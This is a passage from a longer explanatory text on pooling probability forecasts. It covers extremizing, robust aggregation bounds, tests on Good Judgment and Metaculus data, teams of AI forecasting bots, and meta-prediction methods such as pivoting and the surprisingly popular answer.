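Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing in 2014. The first is that random errors near the ends of the probability scale have more room to go towards the middle, so they pull the mean towards 50%. The median largely avoids this problem. The second reason, which applies to the median too, is that each forecaster allows for information they are missing, but others in the group may have it. They wrote that if everyone says 60% for different reasons, a person who knew this would have "a right to much higher confidence".

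Baron and colleagues extremized with the formula

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 2, it turns 60% into 69%. The formula always pushes away from 50%, which makes sense only if the baseline is about 50%.

Lichtendahl and colleagues illustrate the problem with Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about one day in ten. A forecast of 40% there is a strong prediction of rain, but doubling its log-odds lowers it to 31%, as if the forecasters had found evidence against rain. Doubling its distance from the 10% baseline on the log-odds scale raises it to 80%, which is correct for two forecasters with separate evidence who both say 40%. Lichtendahl and colleagues therefore define extremizing as moving the average further from the baseline, and anti-extremizing as any other change.

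They also show when anti-extremizing is right. Two experts estimate the probability that the next loan of a certain type will default. Both start by treating every default rate as equally likely, so their baseline is 50%. Each then sees the outcomes of two past loans. The first expert sees two defaults and reports 75%, while the second sees one default and reports 50%. Their average is 62.5%.

If the experts saw four different loans, they saw three defaults among the four. This supports 4/6, or 67%, which is further from the baseline than the average. Now suppose they had one loan in common. The first expert saw only defaults, so the shared loan must have defaulted, and the loan that only the second expert saw must have been repaid. Together they saw two defaults among three loans, which supports 3/5, or 60%. The pooled figure should therefore move towards the baseline, because both reports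 include the same default.

Anti-extremizing can also be right without any shared evidence. When the bridge engineers disagreed, their average was 28%, but the right answer was the baseline of 20%, and would still be if their findings were independent. Opposite evidence cancels on the log-odds scale, but on that scale the arithmetic mean of two probabilities below 50% is closer to the higher one. When Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to forecasts of loan defaults and faulty used cars, it moved the average towards the base rate in about a fifth of cases.

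### Inferring the overlap from the reports

A decision maker who doesn't know the overlap can put a probability distribution on it and update that too. Ernst and colleagues do this for two forecasters who each see half of the facts, treating every degree of overlap as equally likely beforehand. If both forecasts are above 50%, and q is the higher one, the pooled probability is

1 − (1 − q) / (2p)

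Here are the results for three pairs of forecasts with the same arithmetic mean:

| Forecasts | Known overlap of 50% | Unknown overlap | Separate evidence, log-odds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 80% | 79% | 84% |
| 60% and 80% | 81% | 83% | 86% |
| 50% and 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% |

The unknown-overlap column rises fastest because the gap between the forecasts is evidence about overlap. Forecasters who have seen the same facts give similar answers, so a wide gap suggests they have seen different facts. Two identical forecasts suggest a large overlap, so their agreement counts for less.

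This inference depends on nobody making mistakes. If one forecaster says 50% and the other 90% because one of them misread the evidence, the gap is not evidence of separate sources, and 90% is far too high. The formula also assumes a baseline of 50% and works only for two forecasters. Ernst and colleagues call the choice between such models a practical question, not a mathematical one.

### Preparing for the worst case

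Some researchers avoid assigning probabilities to different kinds of overlap and instead look for a rule that limits the loss in the worst case. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) measure this loss by regret, which is the expected Brier score of the pooled forecast minus that of someone who has all the forecasters' evidence and knows how they got it. Regret equals the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The rule uses only the forecasters' reports and is judged by its largest regret across all situations of a given kind.

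Always saying 50% guarantees a regret of at most 0.25, and no rule can guarantee less if any situation is possible. Suppose two people each see the flip of a different fair coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Together they know the answer, but each says 50% whatever they see, so no formula can recover the answer from their reports.

Excluding such cases greatly improves the guarantees. If one of two experts knows everything the other does, but nobody knows which, the best possible rule has a regret of about 0.0225, a typical gap of 15 percentage points. The arithmetic mean has a regret of 0.0625, a typical gap of 25 points. Its worst case occurs when one expert knows the answer and the other knows only that the baseline is 50%. Always following the more extreme forecast is worse, with a regret of at least 0.071.

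For two experts with separate evidence and an unknown baseline, Arieli and colleagues guess the baseline by averaging the two forecasts, then multiply the forecasts' odds and divide by the odds of the guess. This rule has a regret of 0.026, and no rule can get below 0.0225. But if both experts say 40%, the guess is 40% and so is the answer. The rule never becomes more confident when experts agree, because the same agreement would occur if 40% were the baseline.

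With many experts, not knowing the baseline becomes much more costly. Arieli and colleagues prove that the best guaranteed regret then approaches 0.25 again, even when all the experts' evidence is separate and equally good. To see how this can happen, suppose three quarters of a very large group say 75% and the rest say 25%. Calibrated forecasters could produce this pattern in two opposite situations:

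| Baseline | Share who say 75% if the event will happen | Share who say 75% if it won't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 70% | 96% | 75% |

If the baseline is 50%, the event is almost certain to happen. If it is 70%, the event is almost certain not to happen, because nearly everyone would have said 75% if it were going to.

### A factor of about 1.73

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, found what a decision maker who does know the baseline can guarantee. They consider estimates of any quantity and extremize the average by a fixed factor d:

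pooled estimate = baseline + d × (average − baseline)

In their opening example, US growth has averaged 3% a year, and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average forecast is 1.3%, which is 1.7 points below the 3% baseline. Multiplying that gap by 1.42, their factor for three forecasters, puts the pooled forecast 2.4 points below the baseline, at 0.6%. Multiplying the average itself by 1.42 would give 1.9%, which is closer to normal growth even though most of the models' evidence points to below-normal growth. The factor has to apply to the gap because the gap comes from the forecasters' own evidence.

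The guarantee requires the experts' information to have diminishing returns. Under a simple version of this condition, an expert's information improves the estimate less when more is already known. This version is too weak because it allows cases in which some random number of experts must combine their information before any of them learns anything. In those cases, no rule can guarantee more than following an expert chosen at random.

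Neyman and Roughgarden therefore use a stronger condition, which they call projective substitutes. For any two groups of experts, A and B, A's expected squared error in predicting what B believes must not increase when both groups learn what some further expert knows. The two matching coins violate this condition. The first person can predict the second's belief perfectly, since it is always 50%. Once the second person also learns how the first coin landed, they know the answer, and the first person can no longer predict their belief.

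The table shows what share of the possible improvement over the baseline each method guarantees under this condition. The possible improvement is the reduction in squared error that someone with all the experts' information would achieve.

| Experts | Random expert | Average | Extremized average | Factor d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% | 1.42 |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% | 1.53 |
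| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% | 1.58 |

As the number of experts grows, the factor approaches √3, or about 1.73. Without the baseline, no rule can guarantee more than 36% for five experts, so the baseline helps more here than any refinement of the average.

The factor stays small because it has to work for very different groups. The ideal factor can be n when n experts have completely separate evidence, but it is 1 when they all have the same evidence, and a large factor would then be disastrous. If these were the only two possibilities, the best compromise would be 2n/(n + 1). For ten experts that is 1.8, which is also the number of independent experts they are equivalent to at a correlation of 0.5.

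The factor of 1.73 protects against the worst case and does not estimate the best factor for a typical group, so a decision maker who knows something about the overlap should not use it. For the three factory forecasters, the corresponding factor of 1.42 gives 49%, while the evidence supports 86% if their private items are separate and 40% if they all have the same evidence. The proof also assumes calibrated experts who share a known baseline. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no other rule has a better guarantee for two experts, but they leave open whether a more complicated rule could do better for larger groups.

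The theorem also covers probabilities, since a probability is the expected value of something that is either 0 or 1, but applying the factor to them can give impossible results. With a baseline of 50% and an average of 90%, a factor of 1.73 gives 119%, which has to be cut to 100%. Many forecasters apply the factor to log-odds instead. This avoids impossible values, but the theorem doesn't cover it, so it has to be justified by its accuracy on resolved questions.

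### When the evidence can't settle the question

Arieli and colleagues assume that the hidden state behind the experts' evidence is the outcome itself, so enough separate evidence would make the answer certain. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, drop this assumption and also don't assume that the prior is known. In their model, the experts learn about a hidden state, such as atmospheric conditions, that makes the event more or less likely without deciding it. The decision maker doesn't know how likely the event is under either of the two possible states.

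Suppose the weather is equally likely to be in a state with a 30% chance of rain or one with an 80% chance. Two experts with separate evidence about the state both forecast 75%. Each is therefore 90% sure of the wetter state, and their combined evidence makes that state nearly 99% probable. That puts the pooled chance of rain at 79%, and no further evidence about the state could raise it above 80%. Someone who knew the 55% baseline chance of rain but treated the reports as separate evidence about the rain itself would get 88%.

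Chen and colleagues give a simple rule for two experts with separate evidence about the hidden condition. It combines the forecasts' log-odds and has a regret of 0.0255. They prove that no rule can get below 0.0234, whereas rules for the older problem reach 0.0226. The older rules they tested have a regret above 0.03 in the new setting. If nothing is known about how the experts' evidence is related, the lowest regret that can be guaranteed is 0.25, even if the decision maker knows how often each expert gives each forecast. One way to lower this figure is to ask the experts further questions, which *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) explores.

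## Testing pooling rules on resolved forecasts

How far to move an average depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps, and few groups know this. A group with a long record can instead check which rule would have scored best on its resolved questions. Most such tests use forecasts from the Good Judgment Project or Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public questions.

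### Geopolitical questions

The Good Judgment Project competed in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away, and the organizers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%.

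*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions with over 1,300 forecasters. The extremized geometric mean of the odds had the best Brier score. Without extremizing, the geometric mean of the odds still beat the median and the arithmetic mean, though some more complex rules beat it. The best extremizing factor was uncertain and could have been anything from 1.16 to 3.92. If the geometric mean is 70%, the lowest factor gives 73% and the highest gives 97%.

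A factor fitted to 69 resolved questions may not suit the next 69. In their 2022 preprint *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting their questions into ten parts and testing on each part a rule fitted to the other nine. They used 462 Good Judgment questions with about 500 forecasters each, and 500 general-knowledge statements, each judged true or false by about 100 people. The table gives Brier scores.

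| Rule | Geopolitical questions | General-knowledge statements |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Mean of the middle 20% of forecasts | 0.084 | 0.171 |
| Share of forecasters above 50% | 0.080 | 0.179 |
| Average log-odds | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| Extremized arithmetic mean | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Mean of the five people with the best records | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| Extremized mean, adjusted for a dissenting minority | 0.046 | 0.098 |

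The mean of the middle 20% is close to the median. Averaging the log-odds, which needs no fitted factor, achieved nearly all the gain from extremizing on the geopolitical questions and just over half of it on the general-knowledge statements.

Some of that gain may come from how the rule treats forecasts of 0% and 100%, whose log-odds are infinite. Powell and colleagues changed 0% to 0.05% before averaging. With that change, if one forecaster in five says 0% and the rest say 30%, averaging the log-odds gives 10%, while the arithmetic mean is 24%. Changing 0% to 1% instead would give 17%. As the preprint acknowledges, there is no principled way to choose this number, so the result of any test of average log-odds depends partly on the value the researchers chose.

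The fitted extremizing factor was about 3.4 for the geopolitical questions and about 4 for the statements. These factors are not directly comparable with the 2014 range because they apply to the log-odds of the arithmetic mean, which is usually closer to 50% than the probability obtained by averaging log-odds.

Extremizing by 3.4 is very risky on any single question. It moves an average of 80% away from 50%, to 99%. If the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.04 to almost nothing, but if it doesn't, the error rises from 0.64 to 0.98. The change reduces squared error on average only if such events happen more than about 90% of the time. In the geopolitical data, the extremized mean beat the plain mean on about 85% of questions, but on the others its errors were often much larger than the plain mean's.

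A fitted rule can also score well for reasons that have nothing to do with shared evidence. Powell and colleagues fitted a constant as well as a factor:

pooled log-odds = a + b × (log-odds of the average)

The average forecast was above 50% for about three quarters of the general-knowledge statements, though only half of them were true. The preprint suggests that people were misled because many of the false statements were made by changing a key word in a true one, so they still sounded authoritative. A negative constant corrects for this. With a = −1 and b = 4, roughly the values that worked well in these data, the rule turns an average of 50% into 27% and lowers any average below 58%.

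The rule in the last row of the table recovers some private evidence that averaging dilutes. Suppose most people's forecasts are spread around 30% but a small cluster is at 95%. The cluster gives the distribution a long upper tail, and the rule measures this skew and moves the pooled forecast towards the tail. The direction of the adjustment is learned from the data, and it was towards the tail in both datasets because the minority tended to be right. Powell and colleagues recommend having at least 30 past events and 30 forecasts per event before using this adjustment.

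*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues) examines how different pooling rules improve accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by cancelling random errors. More complex methods also reduced bias and, as the theory predicts, used more of the forecasters' information.

### Old forecasts on Metaculus

People on Metaculus can forecast at any time while a question is open, so some forecasts are much older than others. The next table gives Brier scores for 847 resolved yes/no questions, which had a median of 78 forecasters.

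| Rule | All forecasts weighted equally | Recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean of the odds, extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight improved every rule's score by at least 0.013. Switching from the worst of the three unextremized rules to the best improved the score by only 0.006 to 0.008. Even the arithmetic mean with recency weights scored better than the geometric mean of odds without them.

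A forecast made in March and never updated doesn't reflect the news from June. An equal-weighted average counts it as much as a current forecast, and so gives the June news too little weight. Recency weighting can't help when all the members of a panel answer on the same day, but anyone pooling published estimates from different years has the same problem, and should probably address it before choosing which mean to use.

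Extremizing by 2.5 slightly improved the weighted Brier score but worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so 2.5 was probably too much for this community.

A similar test on 899 Metaculus questions applied Neyman and Roughgarden's factor of about 1.7 to log-odds, and it worked well even though their theorem doesn't cover this use:

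| Rule, with recent forecasts weighted more | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 |
| Average log-odds | 0.116 |
| Average log-odds, extremized from 50% by a fitted factor of 1.55 | 0.111 |
| Average log-odds, extremized from 50% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.111 |
| Average log-odds, extremized from 36% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.106 |

The 36% is the share of these questions that resolved yes, and always forecasting it would have scored 0.230. The improvement from 0.111 to 0.106 supports the argument that extremizing should start from the baseline rather than from 50%. Without recency weights, however, even the best of these rules scored 0.120, worse than the plain average of the log-odds with recency weights.

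### Factors fitted in hindsight

Nobody could have known in advance that 36% of the questions would resolve yes. Using that figure as the baseline probably exaggerates the benefit only a little, because the running share of yes answers mostly stayed between 28% and 37% as questions resolved over the years. With a baseline of 31%, an average of 50% would have become 64% instead of 60%.

A bigger limitation is that one figure for the whole site is a crude baseline. Forecasters share very different evidence about whether a president will survive the month than about whether a company will miss a deadline. A site-wide share can correct a general tendency, but it doesn't reflect what all the forecasters on a particular question knew.

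A community's calibration can also change over time. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasts were underconfident by 22% before 2020 but by only 4% afterwards, so a factor that corrected the early forecasts would have pushed the later ones too far. One test is to fit the factor to the last 100 resolved questions and apply it to the next. Over the most recent 200 or so questions in the data, this method did only slightly better than the plain geometric mean of the odds or the median.

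The differences between the plain rules had shrunk too. On the latest 330 questions, with recency weights, the geometric mean of the odds scored 0.090, the median 0.091 and the arithmetic mean 0.094.

The geometric mean of the probabilities, without rescaling, originally scored 0.114 on Metaculus and beat every other simple rule, but the geometric mean of the odds did better when the test was repeated on newer data. The first rule had done well because it lowers every pooled figure, and Metaculus users at the time were overestimating how often the events they asked about would happen. It is also inconsistent, since forecasts of 20% and 80% give 40% for both the event and its opposite.

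Metaculus has also published a more elaborate pooled forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which it says weights people by past performance and then extremizes. According to a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, its average Brier score over the whole life of all questions was 0.122, against 0.127 for the ordinary community forecast. The Metaculus Prediction later began to do worse than the simple rules. Metaculus explains that the community forecast is still a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. This median is not the most accurate rule in either table, but it needs no fitted factor, and one careless forecaster can hardly move it.

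Pooled forecasts may need little correction in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events happened about as often as the pooled forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low. If these findings hold, extremizing every forecast by the same factor would make calibration worse overall, and forecasters should fit any correction to the subject.

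Shared evidence may also explain why the Good Judgment and Metaculus results differ. Metaculus users can see the community forecast and read each other's comments, so they already share much of what each of them knows. A group whose members forecast without seeing each other's answers should need a larger factor.

### When the choice of mean matters

In 1978, David Seaver found almost no difference between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of the odds. He had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions, and their probabilities were all between 5% and 95%.

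This is consistent with the later results, because the two means are nearly the same in that range. In simulations with ten forecasters whose probabilities mostly lay between 10% and 90%, the means typically differed by less than three percentage points. If one mean is exactly right, a forecast three points away has an expected Brier score only 0.0009 worse, a difference far too small to detect with 100 questions. When the simulated forecasts ranged from about 1% to 99%, the means could differ by as much as 18 points. The Good Judgment questions were meant to have answers in the middle of the scale, but many individuals still gave extreme probabilities, which is why the rules' scores differed so clearly there.

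For the two engineers from earlier, who put the chance of a flood at 10% and 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is 5.05%, nearly five times the 1.04% given by the geometric mean of the odds. If the second engineer lowers the estimate to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean only falls to 5.005%, while the geometric mean falls to 0.33%. Using the arithmetic mean, which barely reflects the change, is a serious mistake if the new estimate came from inspecting the dam, but a sensible precaution if it came from a faulty model.

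We would need many similar cases to distinguish a 5% probability from a 1% probability. Over 100 questions with this pair of forecasts, we would expect about five events if the arithmetic mean is right and about one if the geometric mean is right. Chance can easily add or remove a few events, so we would need a few hundred such questions to be reasonably sure which mean is right. Few datasets contain that many questions with the same pattern of disagreement.

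Published estimates of rare risks sometimes differ less than this. Luisa Rodriguez averaged four estimates of the annual chance of nuclear war, 1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%, and got 1.1%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 0.84%. The choice of pooling rule changes the result by a factor of 1.3, much less than the factor of 5.7 between the highest and lowest estimates.

### Teams of AI forecasters

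Pooling many AI forecasts costs little, so the main question is whether additional forecasts add new information. Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments compare teams of forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Each team's forecast on a yes/no question is the median of its members' forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

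On the 99 questions Metaculus analysed from the spring 2026 tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten of the best bots scored around −2, with no clear difference between team sizes. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at about 50 members. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the following season. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, statistically indistinguishable from the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

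The bots may have made correlated errors, since bots that use the same few language models and news services share evidence and mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, ten equally good bots are equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones, so we would expect the gains from adding bots to stop early. But correlation alone can't explain why the large teams did worse than the small ones, because extra copies of a good forecast don't change the median. The additional bots must also have been less accurate, and the median gives weak bots the same weight as strong ones.

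Bot builders behave as if correlated errors are a problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which reviews Metaculus's analyses and about 80 outside sources, reports that 86% of surveyed prizewinners from autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. One leading open-source bot included Grok because its answers correlated less with those of the other models. Partly for the same reason, the forecasting company Mantic chose a mixture of four models for an experimental system. These choices are only indirect evidence that correlated errors matter, and we can't infer the size of the correlation from them.

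We can measure r, the correlation in the formula for the effective number of forecasters, by taking each bot's distance from a baseline on the log-odds scale and calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Subtracting each forecast from the outcome and correlating the results would make independent forecasters look dependent, because the outcome shifts both errors in the same direction. For example, if two bots both say 70% and the event doesn't happen, they both miss by 70 points, even if 70% was exactly what the evidence supported.

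*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that recalibration also improved the bots' forecasts, lowering their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The method, Platt scaling, fits a constant and a multiplier to the log-odds, as Powell and colleagues did for human averages. It can move forecasts away from 50% or towards it. Many winning bots also limited how close their probabilities could get to 0% or 100%, and these bots tended to score better than the other winners. A bot that misreads a question can be almost certain of the wrong answer, and extremizing would make that mistake worse.

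ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, shows them the current market price on some questions, which makes their shared evidence easy to identify. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. The price is the baseline for these questions, and only a forecaster's departure from it could be private evidence. Since most forecasters would have done better by repeating the price, multiplying their departures together would mainly compound their errors.

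### Rare and distant events

A test on short-run questions can show whether a particular group tends to be too cautious, and whether its members' forecasts add enough new information to justify extremizing. Those findings should carry over when the same group forecasts similar questions, but they are much weaker evidence about events that are rare or decades away.

The main difficulty is choosing the baseline. Suppose a group's average forecast for some catastrophe is 5%, and we apply the factor of 3.4 from the geopolitical questions. Extremizing from 50% gives about 1 in 22,000. If the evidence that everyone shares supports only 1%, extremizing from there gives 73%, and if it supports 5%, the forecast stays at 5%. On Metaculus, the share of past questions that resolved yes gave a usable baseline, but an event that has never happened has no comparable record.

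The extremizing factor may not carry over either. Before an election, one forecaster may have seen a private poll and another may know a campaign manager. Forecasters looking fifty years ahead have mostly read the same arguments and differ in how they judge them, so their pooled forecast needs much less extremizing. They also get no feedback, so the habits that made them well calibrated on questions lasting a few months may not help.

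More short-run questions can't make up for this, because the rules differ most when events are rarest. For forecasts of 1% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is 0.5% and the geometric mean of the odds is 0.03%. In a thousand such questions, we would expect about five events if the arithmetic mean is right, and probably none if the geometric mean is right. Getting even that much evidence about fifty-year risks would require tracking a thousand separate risks for fifty years.

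Direct tests over long periods are possible but slow. *Long range subjective probability* scored forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. The last question could not be resolved until 2022. Even these events had precedents, so forecasters could look up how often borders change or countries acquire nuclear weapons.

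## Asking forecasters to predict each other's answers

A group that forecasts a rare or distant event has no resolved questions from which to estimate its baseline. But its members have some idea of what they all know, and asking each person for both their own forecast and a prediction of the others' average forecast can reveal it. Researchers call the second answer a meta-prediction.

Asking for these predictions can help explain why the three factory forecasters all said 40%. If they had all just read the same alarming article, each would expect the others to say 40% too. If instead the shared evidence supports only 18%, and each moved to 40% because of private evidence, their predictions would differ from their own forecasts. Suppose each knows that the other two have looked for equally strong evidence, which could point either way. Each then expects the others to average about 22%. People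 expect others to have used the shared evidence but not to have found the same private evidence, so a gap between a person's own forecast and their prediction of the others' forecasts suggests that they have private evidence.

### Pivoting

Palley and Soll's method, called pivoting, uses this gap to separate shared from private information and then recombines the two with the right weights. We can apply it to the five coin judges from earlier, whose estimates averaged 55% heads although all their flips together supported 45%.

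One of these judges estimates 50%, which is also her best guess for the share of heads in the other judges' private flips. She knows that the shared flips were 70% heads and that everyone gives them half the weight, so she expects the others' estimates to average 60%, halfway between 50% and 70%. By the same reasoning, the judges who estimate 55% expect an average of 62.5%, and the judge who estimates 60% expects 65%.

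| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the judges' own estimates | (50 + 55 + 55 + 55 + 60)/5 | 55% |
| Average their meta-predictions | (60 + 62.5 + 62.5 + 62.5 + 65)/5 | 62.5% |
| Recover the shared evidence | (62.5 − ½ × 55)/½ | 70% |
| Recover the average private evidence | (55 − ½ × 70)/½ | 40% |
| Recombine them with weights of 1/6 and 5/6 | 70/6 + 40 × 5/6 | 45% |

The last three steps require knowing how much weight the judges gave their own flips, which a real decision maker rarely knows. There is a shortcut for large crowds, where the shared flips are such a small part of the evidence that the private average is almost exactly right. Let k be the total weight of private evidence in the average forecast. In this model,

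average forecast − average meta-prediction = k × (private average − average forecast)

Here k is 1/2, so the gap of −7.5 points is half of the −15 points between the average forecast and the private average. Because k can't be more than 1, a decision maker can move the average forecast by the whole gap, away from the meta-predictions, without passing the private average. Palley and Soll call this the minimal pivot, and here it lowers the forecast from 55% to 47.5%.

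*Neutral Pivoting* proposes moving twice as far. The table shows how much of the average's error remains in a very large crowd.

| Weight k of private evidence | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | None |
| 0.8 | 20% | 60%, in the opposite direction |

Doubling is the largest step that never does worse than the simple average in such a crowd. By the paper's calculation, it beats the minimal pivot in 94% of cases, assuming that the share of people with private evidence and the weight they give it are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. That assumption doesn't suit a panel whose organizer picked each member for knowing something different. Doubling is also risky with few people. For the five coin judges, the neutral pivot gives 40%, which is further from 45% than the minimal pivot's 47.5%.

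Pivoting is exact for averages of samples but only approximate for the probability of an event like the factory's closure, where evidence adds up on the log-odds scale. With forecasts of 40% and meta-predictions of 22%, the minimal pivot gives 58% and the neutral pivot 76%. The evidence supports 86%, so both are much closer than the 40% average.

### How much pivoting gained

Palley and Soll tested pivoting with biased coins in three settings. In the first, everyone saw shared flips and some flips of their own. In the second, only some people had flips of their own. In the third, some people saw extra flips, and those people all saw the same ones. *Neutral Pivoting* reports the typical errors (root mean squared errors) for these data and several other tasks, with coin errors measured in heads per 100 flips.

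| Task | Simple average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has their own flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coins, some people have their own flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Coins, some people see the same extra flips | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Prices of groceries | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Basketball games, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Science statements, easiest | 0.319 | 0.274 | 0.238 |
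| Science statements, hardest | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.422 |

The minimal pivot reduced the error by 29% when everyone had their own flips, but by only 8% when the better-informed people had all seen the same extra flips and so shared any error in them. The reduction was 7% for groceries and less than 1% for basketball, probably because most of what people know about the teams is public.

In the coin experiment, pivoting also helped less when a coin landed heads almost always or almost never. Palley and Soll found that participants' forecasts leaned towards 50. The same lean affected their meta-predictions, and a lean that affects both answers equally doesn't change the gap between them. Extremizing should help most with these coins, so the two corrections address different errors.

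### The surprisingly popular answer

A second question can also help a group choose between answers. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people to answer a yes/no question and predict how others would answer it. Their rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than the group predicted.

One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, presumably because they knew it as a large, historic city in that state. A minority knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, and those who said no also expected most people to say yes. "No" therefore got more votes than the group predicted, which made it the surprisingly popular answer.

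Asking people how confident they were would not have helped, because both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues prove that no rule can always find the right answer from votes and confidence alone. Their proof compares two simplified questions, one modelled on the Philadelphia question and the other on whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In both, people who vote yes are 67% confident and people who vote no are 83% confident.

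| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability of yes | 58% | 33% |
| Share who would vote yes if yes is correct | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would vote yes if no is correct | 67% | 17% |
| Actual share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average probability given to yes | 50% | 50% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The average probability is 50% for both questions. This is below the baseline for Philadelphia, so the private evidence points to no, and above the baseline for Columbia, so the private evidence points to yes. We can detect this difference from the vote predictions, without anyone reporting a baseline. People know how the vote would split under each answer but not which answer is right, so they predict something in between. The actual vote matches the split for the correct answer, and that answer always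 gets a larger share of the vote than predicted.

Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. In another test, art professionals guessed the prices of artworks. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote in effect counted this knowledge once per voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes to select a high price.

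The rule works if people can realistically predict how others would vote under each answer, and in particular if those who know more also know what the rest will think. Otherwise it can fail badly. Suppose 10% of a group believe a conspiracy theory and correctly predict that 10% will say so, while everyone else predicts 2%. The average prediction is below 3%, so the theory is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it, even if it is false. This happens because the non-believers underestimate how many people would believe the theory even if it were false.

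The studies of capitals and artworks also used questions whose answers somebody could already have known, unlike most forecasting questions. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* found that the rule predicted American football games better than media experts and a statistical model did, but describes its results as exploratory.

### Two people who disagree

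Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, show that an infinitely large crowd can settle a yes/no question if everyone gives a probability and just two people who disagree also predict the others' answers.

In the Philadelphia model, a person at 67% expects the group's average probability to be 59.5%, and a person at 17% expects 52.4%. If we plot the expected average against a person's own probability, the line through these two points reaches 64% for someone certain of yes and 50% for someone certain of no. These are the group's averages when yes is correct and when no is correct. The actual average is 50%, so the answer is no.

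This requires people to know what average to expect under each answer, and most people's evidence to be nearly independent once the answer is fixed. Even ideal forecasters can't guarantee the same success in a finite group. The paper proves that when someone asks for forecasts, predictions of those forecasts, predictions of those predictions and so on, no fixed number of levels is always enough to recover what the evidence supports.

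### Finding people with private evidence

In the coin model, a judge whose own estimate is exactly right will also correctly predict the group's average. If the coin lands heads 40% of the time, a judge who believes this expects the others' estimates to average 55%, halfway between 40% and the shared 70%, and in a large crowd they do.

Palley and Satopää use this idea in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (2023). They choose weights that bring the weighted average of the meta-predictions close to the group's actual average forecast, then apply the same weights to the forecasts. Their method had a lower error than the minimal pivot in 11 of the 12 datasets that *Neutral Pivoting* examined. The neutral pivot had the lowest error of all the methods in eight of them.

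*Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (Peker, 2022) applies the same idea by counting how many meta-predictions, or predictions of the group's average, are too high. If the average is 55% and the truth is 40%, the judges who expect an average above 55% are exactly those whose own estimates are above 40%. The share of meta-predictions above the group's average therefore equals the share of estimates above the truth. If 80% of the meta-predictions are too high, the truth should be at the 20th percentile of the estimates.

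This method picks one of the existing estimates, so it can't go outside their range. All five coin judges' meta-predictions are above 55%, so it returns their lowest estimate, 50%, although the evidence supports 45%. It does better in larger groups with more varied opinions. On Palley and Soll's coins, it had the lowest error of the methods Peker compared in groups of more than about 30 people, and in large samples its error was typically about 7% lower than the minimal pivot's.

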